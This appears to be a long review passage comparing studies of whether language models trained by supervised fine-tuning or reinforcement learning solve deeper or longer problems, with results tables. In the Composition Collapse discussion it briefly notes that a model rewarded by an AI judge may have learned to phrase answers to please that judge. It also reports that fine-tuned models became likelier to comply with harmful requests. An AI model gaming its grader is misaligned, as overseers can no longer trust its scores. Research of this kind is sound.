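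The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the coin-flip problems numbered every flip in both the question and the solution, much like the index hints used for addition, while the bit strings had no such labels. But the numbering does not fully explain the results either. Fine-tuning on coin flips without worked examples in the prompt made accuracy on the longest problems worse than it was before fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning with them improved accuracy at every length. On the program task, where the original model was weak, worked examples made little difference. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can preserve an existing ability to handle longer problems but has trouble creating one.

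Later results are more encouraging. Liang and colleagues' Atom-Task model extended written steps to three times the depth it was trained on, and other models have since gone further.

### Full and compressed reasoning steps

*Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training problems needed 8, 16 or 24 arithmetic operations, and the test problems needed 32 to 104. Each problem is a shuffled list of relevant and irrelevant facts, such as "The number of celery equals the number of whelks times 3". Every operation uses the result of the one before, so the number of operations is the reasoning depth. All results are remainders after division by 23, so random guessing would score about 4%.

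The researchers compared three ways of writing the solution. Suppose there is one whelk, three times as many celery as whelks, and four times as many cats as celery.

| Style | Written steps |
|---|---|
| Explicit | celery = 1 × 3 = 3, then cats = 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Composed | cats = 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Implicit | cats = 3 × 4 = 12 |

In the implicit style, the model has to work out the 3 without writing the multiplication that produces it. The next table shows accuracy for the two models with 3 billion parameters. The paper doesn't state how much training data or compression was used to get these scores.

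| Model | Style | 32 operations | 64 operations | 96 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Explicit | 99.8% | 96.6% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Composed | 99.9% | 97.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | Implicit | 99.9% | 97.6% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | Explicit | 100% | 99.6% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | Composed | 100% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | Implicit | 99.0% | 96.5% | 81.6% |

These models were still mostly right at four times the greatest training depth. With explicit steps, Qwen's drop in accuracy between 64 and 96 operations matches a constant error rate, which would give about 95% at 96 operations. Llama scored below the 99% that a constant error rate would give it, so something else went wrong. Text length may be part of the cause, since Llama did better with composed steps, which shorten the solution.

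The task probably explains some of the contrast with parity. In these problems, the model can find the next fact by looking for a word it has just written, such as "celery". The bits in a parity string look alike, so the model can only tell them apart by position. Irrelevant text alone can't be enough to cause failure, because Matsutani and colleagues put plenty of it in their problems. However, the two studies also used different models and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

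Models of every size needed more updates to reach the same accuracy as the number of operations compressed into each step rose from one to two to four. The researchers also compared one pass through 384,000 problems with 64 passes through 6,000, which takes the same amount of computation. The larger, more varied set helped most when the steps were compressed. For composed steps, repeating the 6,000 problems was still better than a single pass through them, but for implicit steps it lowered accuracy on deeper problems. Accuracy at the training depths could stay high even then, so a held-out test at those depths would have missed the drop.

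In a further test, models trained on solutions with two operations per step could solve much deeper problems as long as the number of operations was even. On odd numbers, starting at 25, they scored close to chance. An odd number leaves one operation over, and no training solution included a step with only one operation. As with "rotate, rotate" in the toy task, the training data were consistent with a rule that forbids the missing case.

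The order of the solution steps also affected generalisation. In another experiment, models trained on problems with 8 or 16 operations were tested on problems with 32, 64 or 128. They generalised when the training solutions ran either forwards from the first operation or backwards from the answer, though backward solutions required more data. Models trained on solutions that worked out separate chunks and then combined them failed on the deeper problems, perhaps because they had to keep track of several partial results at once.

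### Shorter and longer inferences

Most tests of depth use only inferences longer than those in training. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, also tested shorter ones. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base, a small model from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on syllogisms about nonsense words. Each problem gives about 40 statements, such as "All daxes are wugs", and a conclusion that follows from some of them. In the first task, the model must select exactly the statements needed to prove the conclusion. In the second, it must name a statement that would follow if the conclusion were false but that the given statements rule out.

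The proofs use chains of "all" statements. The researchers left either the five shortest or the five longest chain lengths out of training. They also trained models on every length, and those models' scores show how hard the short and long problems are when training has included those lengths.

| Task and chain length | T5, trained on all lengths | T5, these lengths left out | GPT-4o mini, trained on all lengths | GPT-4o mini, these lengths left out |
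|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting statements, short | 99% | 84% | 98% | 76% |
| Selecting statements, long | 79% | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| Contradiction, short | 99% | 67% | 98% | 85% |
| Contradiction, long | 76% | 71% | 88% | 86% |

Training the comparison models on long chains raised scores on those chains by at most five points, so most of the errors came from the difficulty of long problems. Without this comparison, the scores would have looked like poor generalisation. However, the test went only five lengths beyond the training range, and each score is the best of two or three runs.

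Leaving out the short chains hurt performance more, even though these problems are easier. For GPT-4o mini, this was partly because it selected too many statements, with about five extra on average when it made this mistake. Counting any selection that contains a valid proof as correct raises its score from 76% to about 85% overall, and by 26 points at the shortest length. The model may have learned that answers are long, much as the DataAlchemy model stretched a one-step problem to two steps. T5 gained only two points from the more lenient scoring.

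The averages also hide large differences between kinds of syllogism. On one kind, GPT-4o mini's accuracy at selecting statements for short chains fell from 91% to 20% when its training data excluded those chains. On the simplest kind, which has a single chain, it fell only from 100% to 89%. Some errors occurred because the model confused two kinds of syllogism with similar conclusions. It could then invent a statement to complete the wrong proof.

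Vargas Guzmán and colleagues call success on shorter inferences "compositionality" and success on longer ones "recursiveness". They conclude that language models lack "true compositionality". However, scores of 67% to 85% suggest that the ability is present but unreliable, and that it depends on the kind of inference.

### New maps and longer routes

A model may also be able to apply a procedure to new material but not to extend it. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested these two abilities separately, using small eight-layer transformers and simulated pretraining. The models first trained on 10 million random walks over several grid maps to learn which places are connected. They then trained on shortest routes of at most 20 moves between places on one of the maps. The prompt gives only the start and the destination, and the model answers with a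 list of compass directions.

The models found a shortest route over 90% of the time on maps for which fine-tuning had included no routes. They had already trained on random walks through these maps, so only the task of finding short routes was new there. The result is still good evidence that the models learned a reusable rule, because training on random walks alone had not taught them to find any shortest routes.

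Longer routes were much harder. To find out why, the researchers cut each long route into two parts of at most 20 moves and tested the model on each part.

| Measure | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77% | 53% |
| Both parts correct when tested separately | 85% | 80% |
| Whole route correct, given that both parts were | 81% | 59% |

Difficult stretches explain only a little of the decline. Even when the model could solve both parts, it failed on 41% of the longest routes. Untrained positions are an unlikely cause because the random walks were longer than any fine-tuning route. One possible cause is that the answer records the moves but not the places reached. The model therefore has to work out its current location from all its earlier moves, whereas Matsutani and colleagues' models output each new value. Some failed routes contained impossible moves, as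 one would expect if the model had worked out its location incorrectly.

Tong and colleagues raised accuracy on 30-move routes to nearly 90% by adding routes of 32 and 34 moves, equal to about 1% of the training data. Adding routes of 22 and 24 moves helped much less, even in larger numbers, and adding routes of 80 moves lowered accuracy. Training on slightly longer routes is useful to a developer who knows how long the real problems will be, but the improvement is not length generalisation, because 30-move routes then fall within the range of training lengths.

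Fine-tuning on a fixed amount of data transferred better to new maps when the data contained more questions rather than more answers to each. Accuracy was 94% with one answer per question, compared with 82% with fewer questions and 32 answers to each. The same was true when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on roughly 1,000 maths word problems about gains and losses. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 82% with problems chosen to cover many different sets of operations, but only to 72% with ten solutions each to a smaller number of problems.

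### Learning from the prompt or from fine-tuning

The advantage of prompting that Anil and colleagues saw also appears in tests of factual knowledge. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, then asked it about things that followed from those facts.

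One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities. The fine-tuning data gave a person's name followed by a description, such as the director of a certain film. The test gave the description and asked for the name. Gemini was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, even though random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model kept choosing other names that had appeared as answers during training.

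Part of the explanation may be how the model accesses the information. Attention can retrieve a fact from the prompt at any layer, but a fact stored in the weights may be available only in certain layers, as with Anna's teacher's doctor, or only when the question resembles the training text.

The advantage of prompting was not universal:

- In a dataset with 110 categories of animals and objects, all with nonsense names, fine-tuning alone gave above-chance results on reversed facts. Other facts in the training set may have supported the reversed ones.
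- When the training data gave only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, both methods had difficulty inferring its other properties.
- A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

The researchers also invented a procedure that transforms mathematical expressions, and tested models on combinations of rules absent from training. Prompting was better with few examples, and fine-tuning improved with more examples. Both methods did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, so composition was not the main difficulty in this task.

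Lampinen and colleagues could often make fine-tuning match or beat prompting. They had a model read the training facts in its prompt and write out what followed from them, including reversals, then added this text to the training data. But this makes the test partly familiar, because a model that has trained on a fact in both directions no longer has to work out the reversal for itself.

### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

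In 2025 Tianzhe Chu and colleagues summed up a comparison of the two main kinds of fine-tuning in the title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use left and right in the test. These are the results for the text-only versions under the new rules:

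| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

A model that kept giving compass directions would score close to zero on the navigation test, so the 1.3% score may reflect a fixed habit more than an inability to navigate. Both methods trained the model under a single rule, and neither penalised it for ignoring the rule in the prompt. Reinforcement learning still preserved the model's ability to follow a new rule. This is good evidence that the methods differ in this setup, but the paper's title is much broader than the experiment.

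*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought. For this paper, Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models that had only been pretrained, using about 20,000 maths problems with long, checked solutions written by a stronger model, and then tested them on other subjects as well. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths, but its results elsewhere were mixed, in line with earlier reports that SFT does not generalise. Over eight passes, scores in several other areas fell at first, then recovered and rose above their starting level. Training for 16 passes at a high constant learning rate eventually lowered scores again, even in maths.

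The content of the solutions mattered as much as the length of training. The table shows Qwen3-14B's scores on competition maths (AIME 2024), programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and following instructions (IFEval).

| Fine-tuning data | Maths | Programming | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
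| The same maths, with only the final summaries | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath, with lower-quality solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Number game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

In the number game, Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much as in Chu and colleagues' card game. Training on it raised the science score by nine points, twice as much as training on the maths summaries. The game can't have taught the model any science, and Ren and colleagues suggest that the model instead transfers habits such as checking an answer or going back to try another approach. The model may already have known how to do these things and learned from fine-tuning to do them more often.

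Stronger models benefited more. The maths data with long reasoning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score by about 18 points, but the 8-billion-parameter version's by only 2. Even smaller models gained little or got worse, and wrote longer answers. After fine-tuning, the models were also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The two fine-tuning studies' results on repetition seem to conflict. With the same number of updates, Qwen3-14B scored 59.9% in science after eight passes through 2,500 problems, and 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. Matsutani and colleagues found that more varied data worked better for compressed steps, but they used 64 passes instead of eight and measured success on deeper problems of the same kind. Moderate repetition may help a model learn a long, complicated way of reasoning, while heavy repetition may lead it to memorise short solutions,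 but neither study tested this directly.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) examines the source and mixture of the training solutions. When Ren and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the solutions with DeepSeek-R1, the results changed only modestly, so the quality and form of the solutions seem to have mattered more than which strong model wrote them.

None of this settles whether SFT generalises to deeper or longer problems, because researchers use the word "generalise" for very different tests.

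| Study | What changed after training | Greater depth or length? | Another subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Longer strings and programs, or more ones | Yes | No |
| Matsutani and colleagues | More operations | Yes | No |
| Vargas Guzmán and colleagues | Shorter or longer chains | Yes, in one of the two tests | No |
| Tong and colleagues | New maps or longer routes | Yes, for the routes | No |
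| Lampinen and colleagues | Reversed facts, new inferences or new combinations of rules | No | No |
| Chu and colleagues | The rules of the task | No | No |
| Ren and colleagues | From maths to programming, science and other areas | No | Yes |

A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, the route-finding models handled new maps but not longer routes.

Tong and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with SFT on the longer routes. They started reinforcement learning from a model that had made one pass through the fine-tuning data, and rewarded it for each correct shortest route. Its accuracy stayed stable through many further passes, while accuracy under continued SFT rose at first and then fell sharply. But reinforcement learning never beat the best SFT model, either on longer routes or on new maps. Letting each model make ten attempts and keeping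 the shortest route raised accuracy for both methods, but SFT stayed ahead and accuracy still fell as routes got longer.

In *Zipping the Thought*, by contrast, reinforcement learning after SFT enabled models to solve problems with an odd number of operations, on which they had scored near chance after SFT alone. The two results are compatible. The route-finding models had already seen every kind of move they needed but struggled to sustain a long sequence. The arithmetic models had never seen a step with a single operation, and reinforcement learning gave them a chance to discover one by trial and error.

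## Reinforcement learning on shallow problems

Reinforcement learning gives a model no worked solutions to copy, so it can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. Whether training on shallow problems helps with deeper ones may therefore depend on what the training rewards. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using string functions like those in the toy task to compare training on single functions with training on pairs.

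### Single functions and pairs

The task has 25 functions, such as removing vowels or writing every letter twice, with meaningless names like func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved single-function problems with the code in the prompt. The researchers kept its correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to learn what each name stood for. Later prompts gave only the names, as in func_2(func_16(x)). Reinforcement learning used one group of functions, and the tests used the other, which had appeared only in the first stage of training.

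| Functions to apply | After practice on single functions | After practice on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 25% | 64% |
| 3 | Near 0% | 27% |
| 4 | Near 0% | About 15% |
| 5 | Near 0% | About 5% |
| 6 | Near 0% | 2% or less |

Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but barely improved it on combinations. Training on pairs also improved accuracy on combinations of three and four functions, though accuracy fell faster with each added function than it would have with a constant error rate per function. A score of 64% on pairs implies 80% per function, which would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four. The faster drop may be partly because several functions lengthen the string, for example by adding its mirror image, and the model had learned each function on strings of 3 to 10 characters.

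Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. The model trained on single functions ignored the composition in more than half of its answers, typically by applying one function and stopping. In over a third, it misread how the functions fitted together. The model trained on pairs never ignored the composition, and its most common error was applying an individual function incorrectly.

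The first stage of training may have caused some of the original errors. Llama had just trained on over 100,000 examples that each used only one function, so it may have learned to stop after one, much as some DataAlchemy models learned always to carry out two steps. If so, reinforcement learning on pairs would have undone that habit as well as taught Llama to combine functions. Testing the original Llama on pairs, with the code in the prompt, would help to separate these effects.

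Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. If so, the trained model's lead over the starting model should shrink when both get many attempts. This happened on problems with one or two functions. On five-function problems, however, a model trained on both single functions and pairs led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Guessing rarely produces the right string, so this is good evidence that the model could now solve problems it practically could not solve before training.

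The researchers also tried next-token training on the same pairs. In each round, the model attempted the problems and then trained on its own correct solutions. It reached only 15% on pairs of held-out functions and never exceeded 2.6% on compositions of three, so it had barely learned to compose even at the training depth. The solutions came from a model that seldom composed functions properly, so this result doesn't show that SFT can't teach composition. Liang and colleagues' Atom-Task model, which trained on correct three-step solutions, extended them to nine steps.

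Practice on pairs of string functions also helped with the number game Countdown. The researchers fine-tuned models on the basic skills of both tasks, then used reinforcement learning on strings alone. With three numbers, accuracy was about 17% before reinforcement learning, 20% after practice on single functions and 35% after practice that included pairs. With four numbers, the last model scored about 6% and the others close to zero. A model that had practised pairs without any Countdown training failed completely. The transferred skill may simply have been a habit of working through multi-step problems to the end.

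Training on the parts separately has also worked poorly in mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem required both. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because the training never rewarded combining the skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on individual skills did not reliably prepare models for composed tasks either, although training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills.

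### When reinforcement learning did not teach composition

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes a case where practice on combinations did not help either. The task is arithmetic modulo 11, with symbols that stand for different numbers in each problem. Some problems give a starting number and a list of steps and ask for the result, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked problems of two to five steps.

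Krishnamurthy and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems, in which later parts use earlier answers. Accuracy on these chains rose substantially when the fine-tuning examples had included two-part chains, but otherwise did not improve, even though the model had the skills needed for the separate parts. They conclude that reinforcement learning extends composition but "does not learn composition from scratch", and acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

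The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a smaller model, trained only a small set of added weights, and had 1,024 practice problems instead of 50,000. The most important difference may be the size of the jump, which was from one function to two for Yuan and colleagues' model and from single problems to chains of at least three for Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model.

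A large jump is a problem because of how the training method assigns credit. Both studies used versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at each problem. The credit for an attempt with reward r is:

credit = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and each success earns a reward of 1, each successful attempt gets a credit of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with 15% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

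Lucky answers make things worse because training rewards the faulty reasoning that came before them. In the modulo-11 task, a random guess is right one time in eleven, so a group of eight guesses is more likely than not to include a correct one. Yuan and colleagues' strings are much harder to guess, so a reward usually meant the model had applied both functions correctly.

Another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues fits this explanation. A model can solve either kind of problem by working forwards through the steps or backwards from the end, but each method suits one kind better. The researchers fine-tuned separate models on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, all with two to five steps. The table shows accuracy on problems of six to nine steps.

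| Solutions in fine-tuning | Number to find | After fine-tuning | After practice on 2–5 steps | After practice on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | Start | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Backward | Result | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Forward | Start | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Forward | Result | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Mixed | Start | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |
| Mixed | Result | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |

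In the second and third rows, accuracy started close to the 9% expected from guessing, and even training at the tested depth did not raise it. In the first row, the model started with a method that sometimes worked, and training at the tested depth made it reliable.

Practice on problems of two to five steps did not have this effect. After fine-tuning, the backward model already found the starting number in nearly all problems of that length, so most groups of attempts would have contained only successes, from which it could learn nothing. The mixed model gained from shallow practice, mainly by learning which method to use for each kind of problem. The models in the last column practised at the depth of the test, so their large gains are not depth generalisation.

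### Turning easy problems into deeper ones

Ordinary maths training also runs out of useful problems. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,000 maths problems and found that it soon solved about 75% of them on every attempt. They therefore link pairs of problems so that the second depends on the answer to the first. For example, if the first answer is 7 and the second problem contains the number 1, they call the first answer X and replace the 1 with Y, where Y is 6 less than X.

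They then tested models on chains of three linked problems. The comparison models had practised only on the original, separate problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Practice on single problems | Practice on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains could come partly from solving each problem more reliably. For the smallest model, an increase in accuracy from 74% to 89% per problem would be enough to explain the gain. But its average score on ordinary benchmarks rose by only about 3 points, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation. Familiarity with the format may also have helped, because the comparison models had never practised on linked problems.

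Further experiments with the smallest model suggest that linking the problems matters. With 12,000 training problems in each case, its average benchmark score was 30.3% after training on linked pairs, 28.1% on the original problems and 24.8% on prompts that placed two unlinked problems side by side. Giving the model the first answer reduced the score for linked pairs to 28.0%, so the model benefited from having to find that answer itself. Only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the correct final answer with a wrong first answer, which means rewards rarely went to lucky solutions.

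Training on deeper problems did not always give better results. Starting with chains of three gave 29.8%, slightly less than starting with pairs. Training on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three raised the average to 34.4% after the pairs and 36.4% after the chains of three, though this sequence also involved more training.

### Combining facts that a model knows

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu and colleagues separate failures of composition from missing knowledge, using 390 questions about historical events, such as ranking four events by date. A question counts only if the model passes two checks, which they call a double gate. The model must give every fact correctly across several rewordings and answer every sub-question correctly on its own. They call a wrong answer to a question that meets both conditions a residual composition failure.

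They use "depth" for the number of facts in a question, from 2 to 11, but no fact depends on another, so this is not reasoning depth. Ranking eight events mainly requires more dates and comparisons than ranking four. Their results also group questions that have seven, nine and eleven facts with those that have four, six and eight.

Three models with almost the same factual reliability (88% to 90%) failed at very different rates on questions with two facts. Qwen3-8B failed 0 of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25 and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as the one between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 only about once in a thousand times. Yu and colleagues link the difference to training, since Qwen3 learned through reinforcement learning with checked answers, while DeepHermes learned to imitate written reasoning.

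But the models also differ in their pretraining, and the gap in their failure rates depends on the questions. In a larger test with 360 short questions per model, Qwen3 failed none, Qwen2.5 failed 11% and DeepHermes failed 16%. In a pilot that added scientific facts, all three failed between 21% and 27%, and DeepHermes did slightly better than Qwen2.5.

To isolate the effect of training, the researchers used reinforcement learning on copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows residual failure, so lower is better.

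| Facts in the question | Before training | Trained on 2 and 4 | Trained on 2, 4 and 6 | Trained on 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 69.8% | 24.5% | 8.5% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 59.5% | 27.9% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 81.1% | 74.2% | 71.9% | 36.0% |

The models in the last two columns also trained for longer and had more trainable weights, so only those two columns are directly comparable. Adding eight-fact questions to the training cut the failure rate on them from 72% to 36%.

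Training on questions with two and four facts reduced failure by about 20 points at six facts and 7 points at eight. The scores before training come from only 38 questions at six facts and 37 at eight, so each has a margin of error of about 13 points. The paper also reports two sets of scores for another trained version of the model, which differ by up to 7 points. The improvement at six facts is probably real, but the one at eight could be noise.

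The much larger gains at the trained sizes may come partly from memorised answers. The numbers of training questions (120, 210 and 300) exactly match the numbers of benchmark questions with the same numbers of facts, so they may be the same questions.

The other reason is that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether answers were correct. In a sample weighted towards doubtful cases, it accepted only 24% of the Qwen2.5 answers that a human considered right. Training rewarded answers that passed a similar check, so the model may have learned partly to phrase its answers in a way the judge accepts.

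SFT on the same questions did not produce comparable gains. The failure rate at four facts was 70% before training, 64% after training on answers alone, and 77% after training on answers with reasoning.

Qwen3-8B failed much less often when it could write more reasoning. The usual prompt asked for no more than four sentences. With up to 16,000 tokens, the model corrected 13 of 18 earlier failures at four facts, 7 of 10 at six and 3 of 4 at eight. Its failure rates were then 29%, 19% and 23%, whereas under the usual prompt they rose from 57% to 92%. Failure on ranking questions fell to 4%, but it remained at 53% on questions about which events came before or after another.

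Much of Qwen3's apparent limit on combining facts came from having too little space to write out its reasoning. The training experiment kept the short format, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning would help as much if the model could reason at length.

Retrieval problems do not explain all the failures. Yu and colleagues also put invented facts in the prompt and asked Qwen2.5 to combine them. The model still failed most of the questions whose parts it could answer. The paper gives the failure rate as 88.9%, but its results for each task type add up to 28 failures in 36 questions, or 78%.

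### Losing a good method on harder problems

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model a good method that it stops using when the problems change. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this in Pang and Wang's task of finding inputs for a given output, where its accuracy fell from about 90% to 6% on functions that change the string's length. Those functions also use remainders after division by 5 instead of 10, so length was not the only change.

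The researchers used another model to classify each solution as derivation or enumeration. In derivation, the model being tested works out most digits from the function and the output. In enumeration, it guesses complete inputs and checks them. Derivation accounted for 85% of solutions on the familiar kind of problem but only 48% on the length-changing functions, so the model had learned the better method but often failed to use it where it was needed.

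The remedy was to give half the training problems a single correct answer, even though the test problems ask for several. Guessing is much less likely to succeed when only one string is right, so a larger share of the rewards goes to answers the model derived. The table shows averages over three runs on the length-changing functions.

| Training problems | Solutions using derivation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
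| Several answers | 48.3% | 5.3% |
| Half several answers, half one answer | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The repair is only partial, since most solutions now used the right method but still failed. The change of method also explains only part of the improvement. Even if every correct answer came from derivation, using it about twice as often would have raised accuracy only to about 10%, so the rest of the improvement must have come from carrying out the derivations better.

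Too many single-answer problems made the model less accurate. With three of them for every ordinary problem, the model used derivation most often, but it made more mistakes doing so and sometimes gave too few answers. Adding more kinds of several-answer functions did not fix the problem, so variety alone doesn't explain the benefit of single-answer problems.

Pang and Wang also explain how a reward for the final answer can favour one method of reasoning. Let p(s) be the model's chance of eventually reaching a correct answer after writing the text s. If the next token changes the text to s′, the appropriate credit for that token is:

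credit for the token = p(s′) − p(s)

Over a whole solution, these credits add up to the final reward minus the initial chance of success. Working out one digit of a six-digit input can rule out 90% of the possibilities, which may raise p considerably, while rejecting one complete guess rules out only one in a million. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, but Pang and Wang show that, with large groups, its average effect favours the tokens that raise p.

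This theory predicts that making guessing less efficient will encourage derivation. Two further experiments support this prediction, as a shorter token limit during training and extra restrictions on the digits both increased the use of derivation. The theory explains which method training rewards, but not why the model stops using that method on unfamiliar functions.

### When depth transferred

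Training on shallow problems helped with deeper ones when the shallow problems already required the model to combine skills. They also had to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, but not so hard that the model never succeeded except by luck. Pairs of functions met these conditions for Yuan and colleagues' model. Problems of two to five steps were too easy for Krishnamurthy and colleagues' backward model, and chains of three to five parts were apparently too hard for their model without composition examples.

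Whether a problem is too hard depends on pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, the word-problem study described earlier, the pretrained model could sometimes solve problems slightly deeper than those it was trained on but almost never much deeper ones, so only the slightly deeper problems could give reinforcement learning many successes to reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues write that the study found that practice on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining carried over to harder ones.

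Pretraining thus has to supply the individual skills and at least occasional success at combining them. It is less clear whether it must also supply examples of combination. Yuan and colleagues left compositions out of the first stage of fine-tuning, but Llama had almost certainly seen nested functions in the code it was pretrained on. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid this uncertainty in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* by using an artificial grammar of rewriting rules with a known pretraining distribution. They argue that reinforcement learning can build new strategies from simpler skills.

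Even under good conditions, the benefit shrank quickly as problems got deeper. Training on pairs of functions helped substantially on problems that combined three, less on those with four and very little on those with six. Developers can increase the training depth in stages, as Xu and colleagues did, but each stage requires new problems at the next depth.

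## Tests of released models whose training data are unknown

Yuan and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning themselves, so they knew that their model had been trained on pairs of functions and not on triples. People who test a released model usually do not know what it was trained on. They can make problems deeper or longer, but a model that solves 40-step problems may have been trained on 40-step problems. The scores therefore show the range of problems the model can solve, but are only indirect evidence of generalisation.

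In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. On a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, it made a mistake after about four. The researchers suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. This is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic, which developed the model, can check it.

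Testers can reduce this uncertainty by writing problems that are unlikely to be in any training set. Fresh random numbers rule out memorised answers, but the model may still have trained on the same kind of problem. Testers can also split text into tokens in unusual ways or define operations in the prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used prompts in which an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". With both symbols, "Eager Proud" becomes "Humble Listless". The models could already produce many opposites, but had to learn what the symbols meant from examples in the prompt.

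Adding examples of the single operations to the prompt usually lowered accuracy on combined problems across 12 open models, mostly from 2023. For Llama-13B, accuracy fell by 7.5% on average as the number of examples per operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and the more examples of an operation the prompt contained, the more often they did only that one. Adding examples of the combination helped. Much of the failure therefore came from imitating the wrong examples rather than from being unable to carry out two steps.

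### Chained school problems

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of released models on linked pairs of problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They replaced a number in the second problem of each pair with X, the answer to the first. In one pair, the first problem is to find the number of female unicorns in Scotland, which is 6. The second is to find the size of Timothy's locker, which is eight times as large as Peter's locker of X cubic inches, so the final answer is 48.

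A model's expected accuracy on pairs is the product of its accuracies on the two separate problems. The table shows how many percentage points below this the models scored in October 2024.

| Family | Larger model | Shortfall | Smaller model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Pro | 5.8 | Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 4.9 | 8B | 27.5 |
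| Gemma 2 | 27B | 18.0 | 9B | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 72B | 2.6 | 7B | 21.9 |

The single problems hid most of these differences. GPT-4o mini scored above 90% on GSM8K, nearly as high as GPT-4o.

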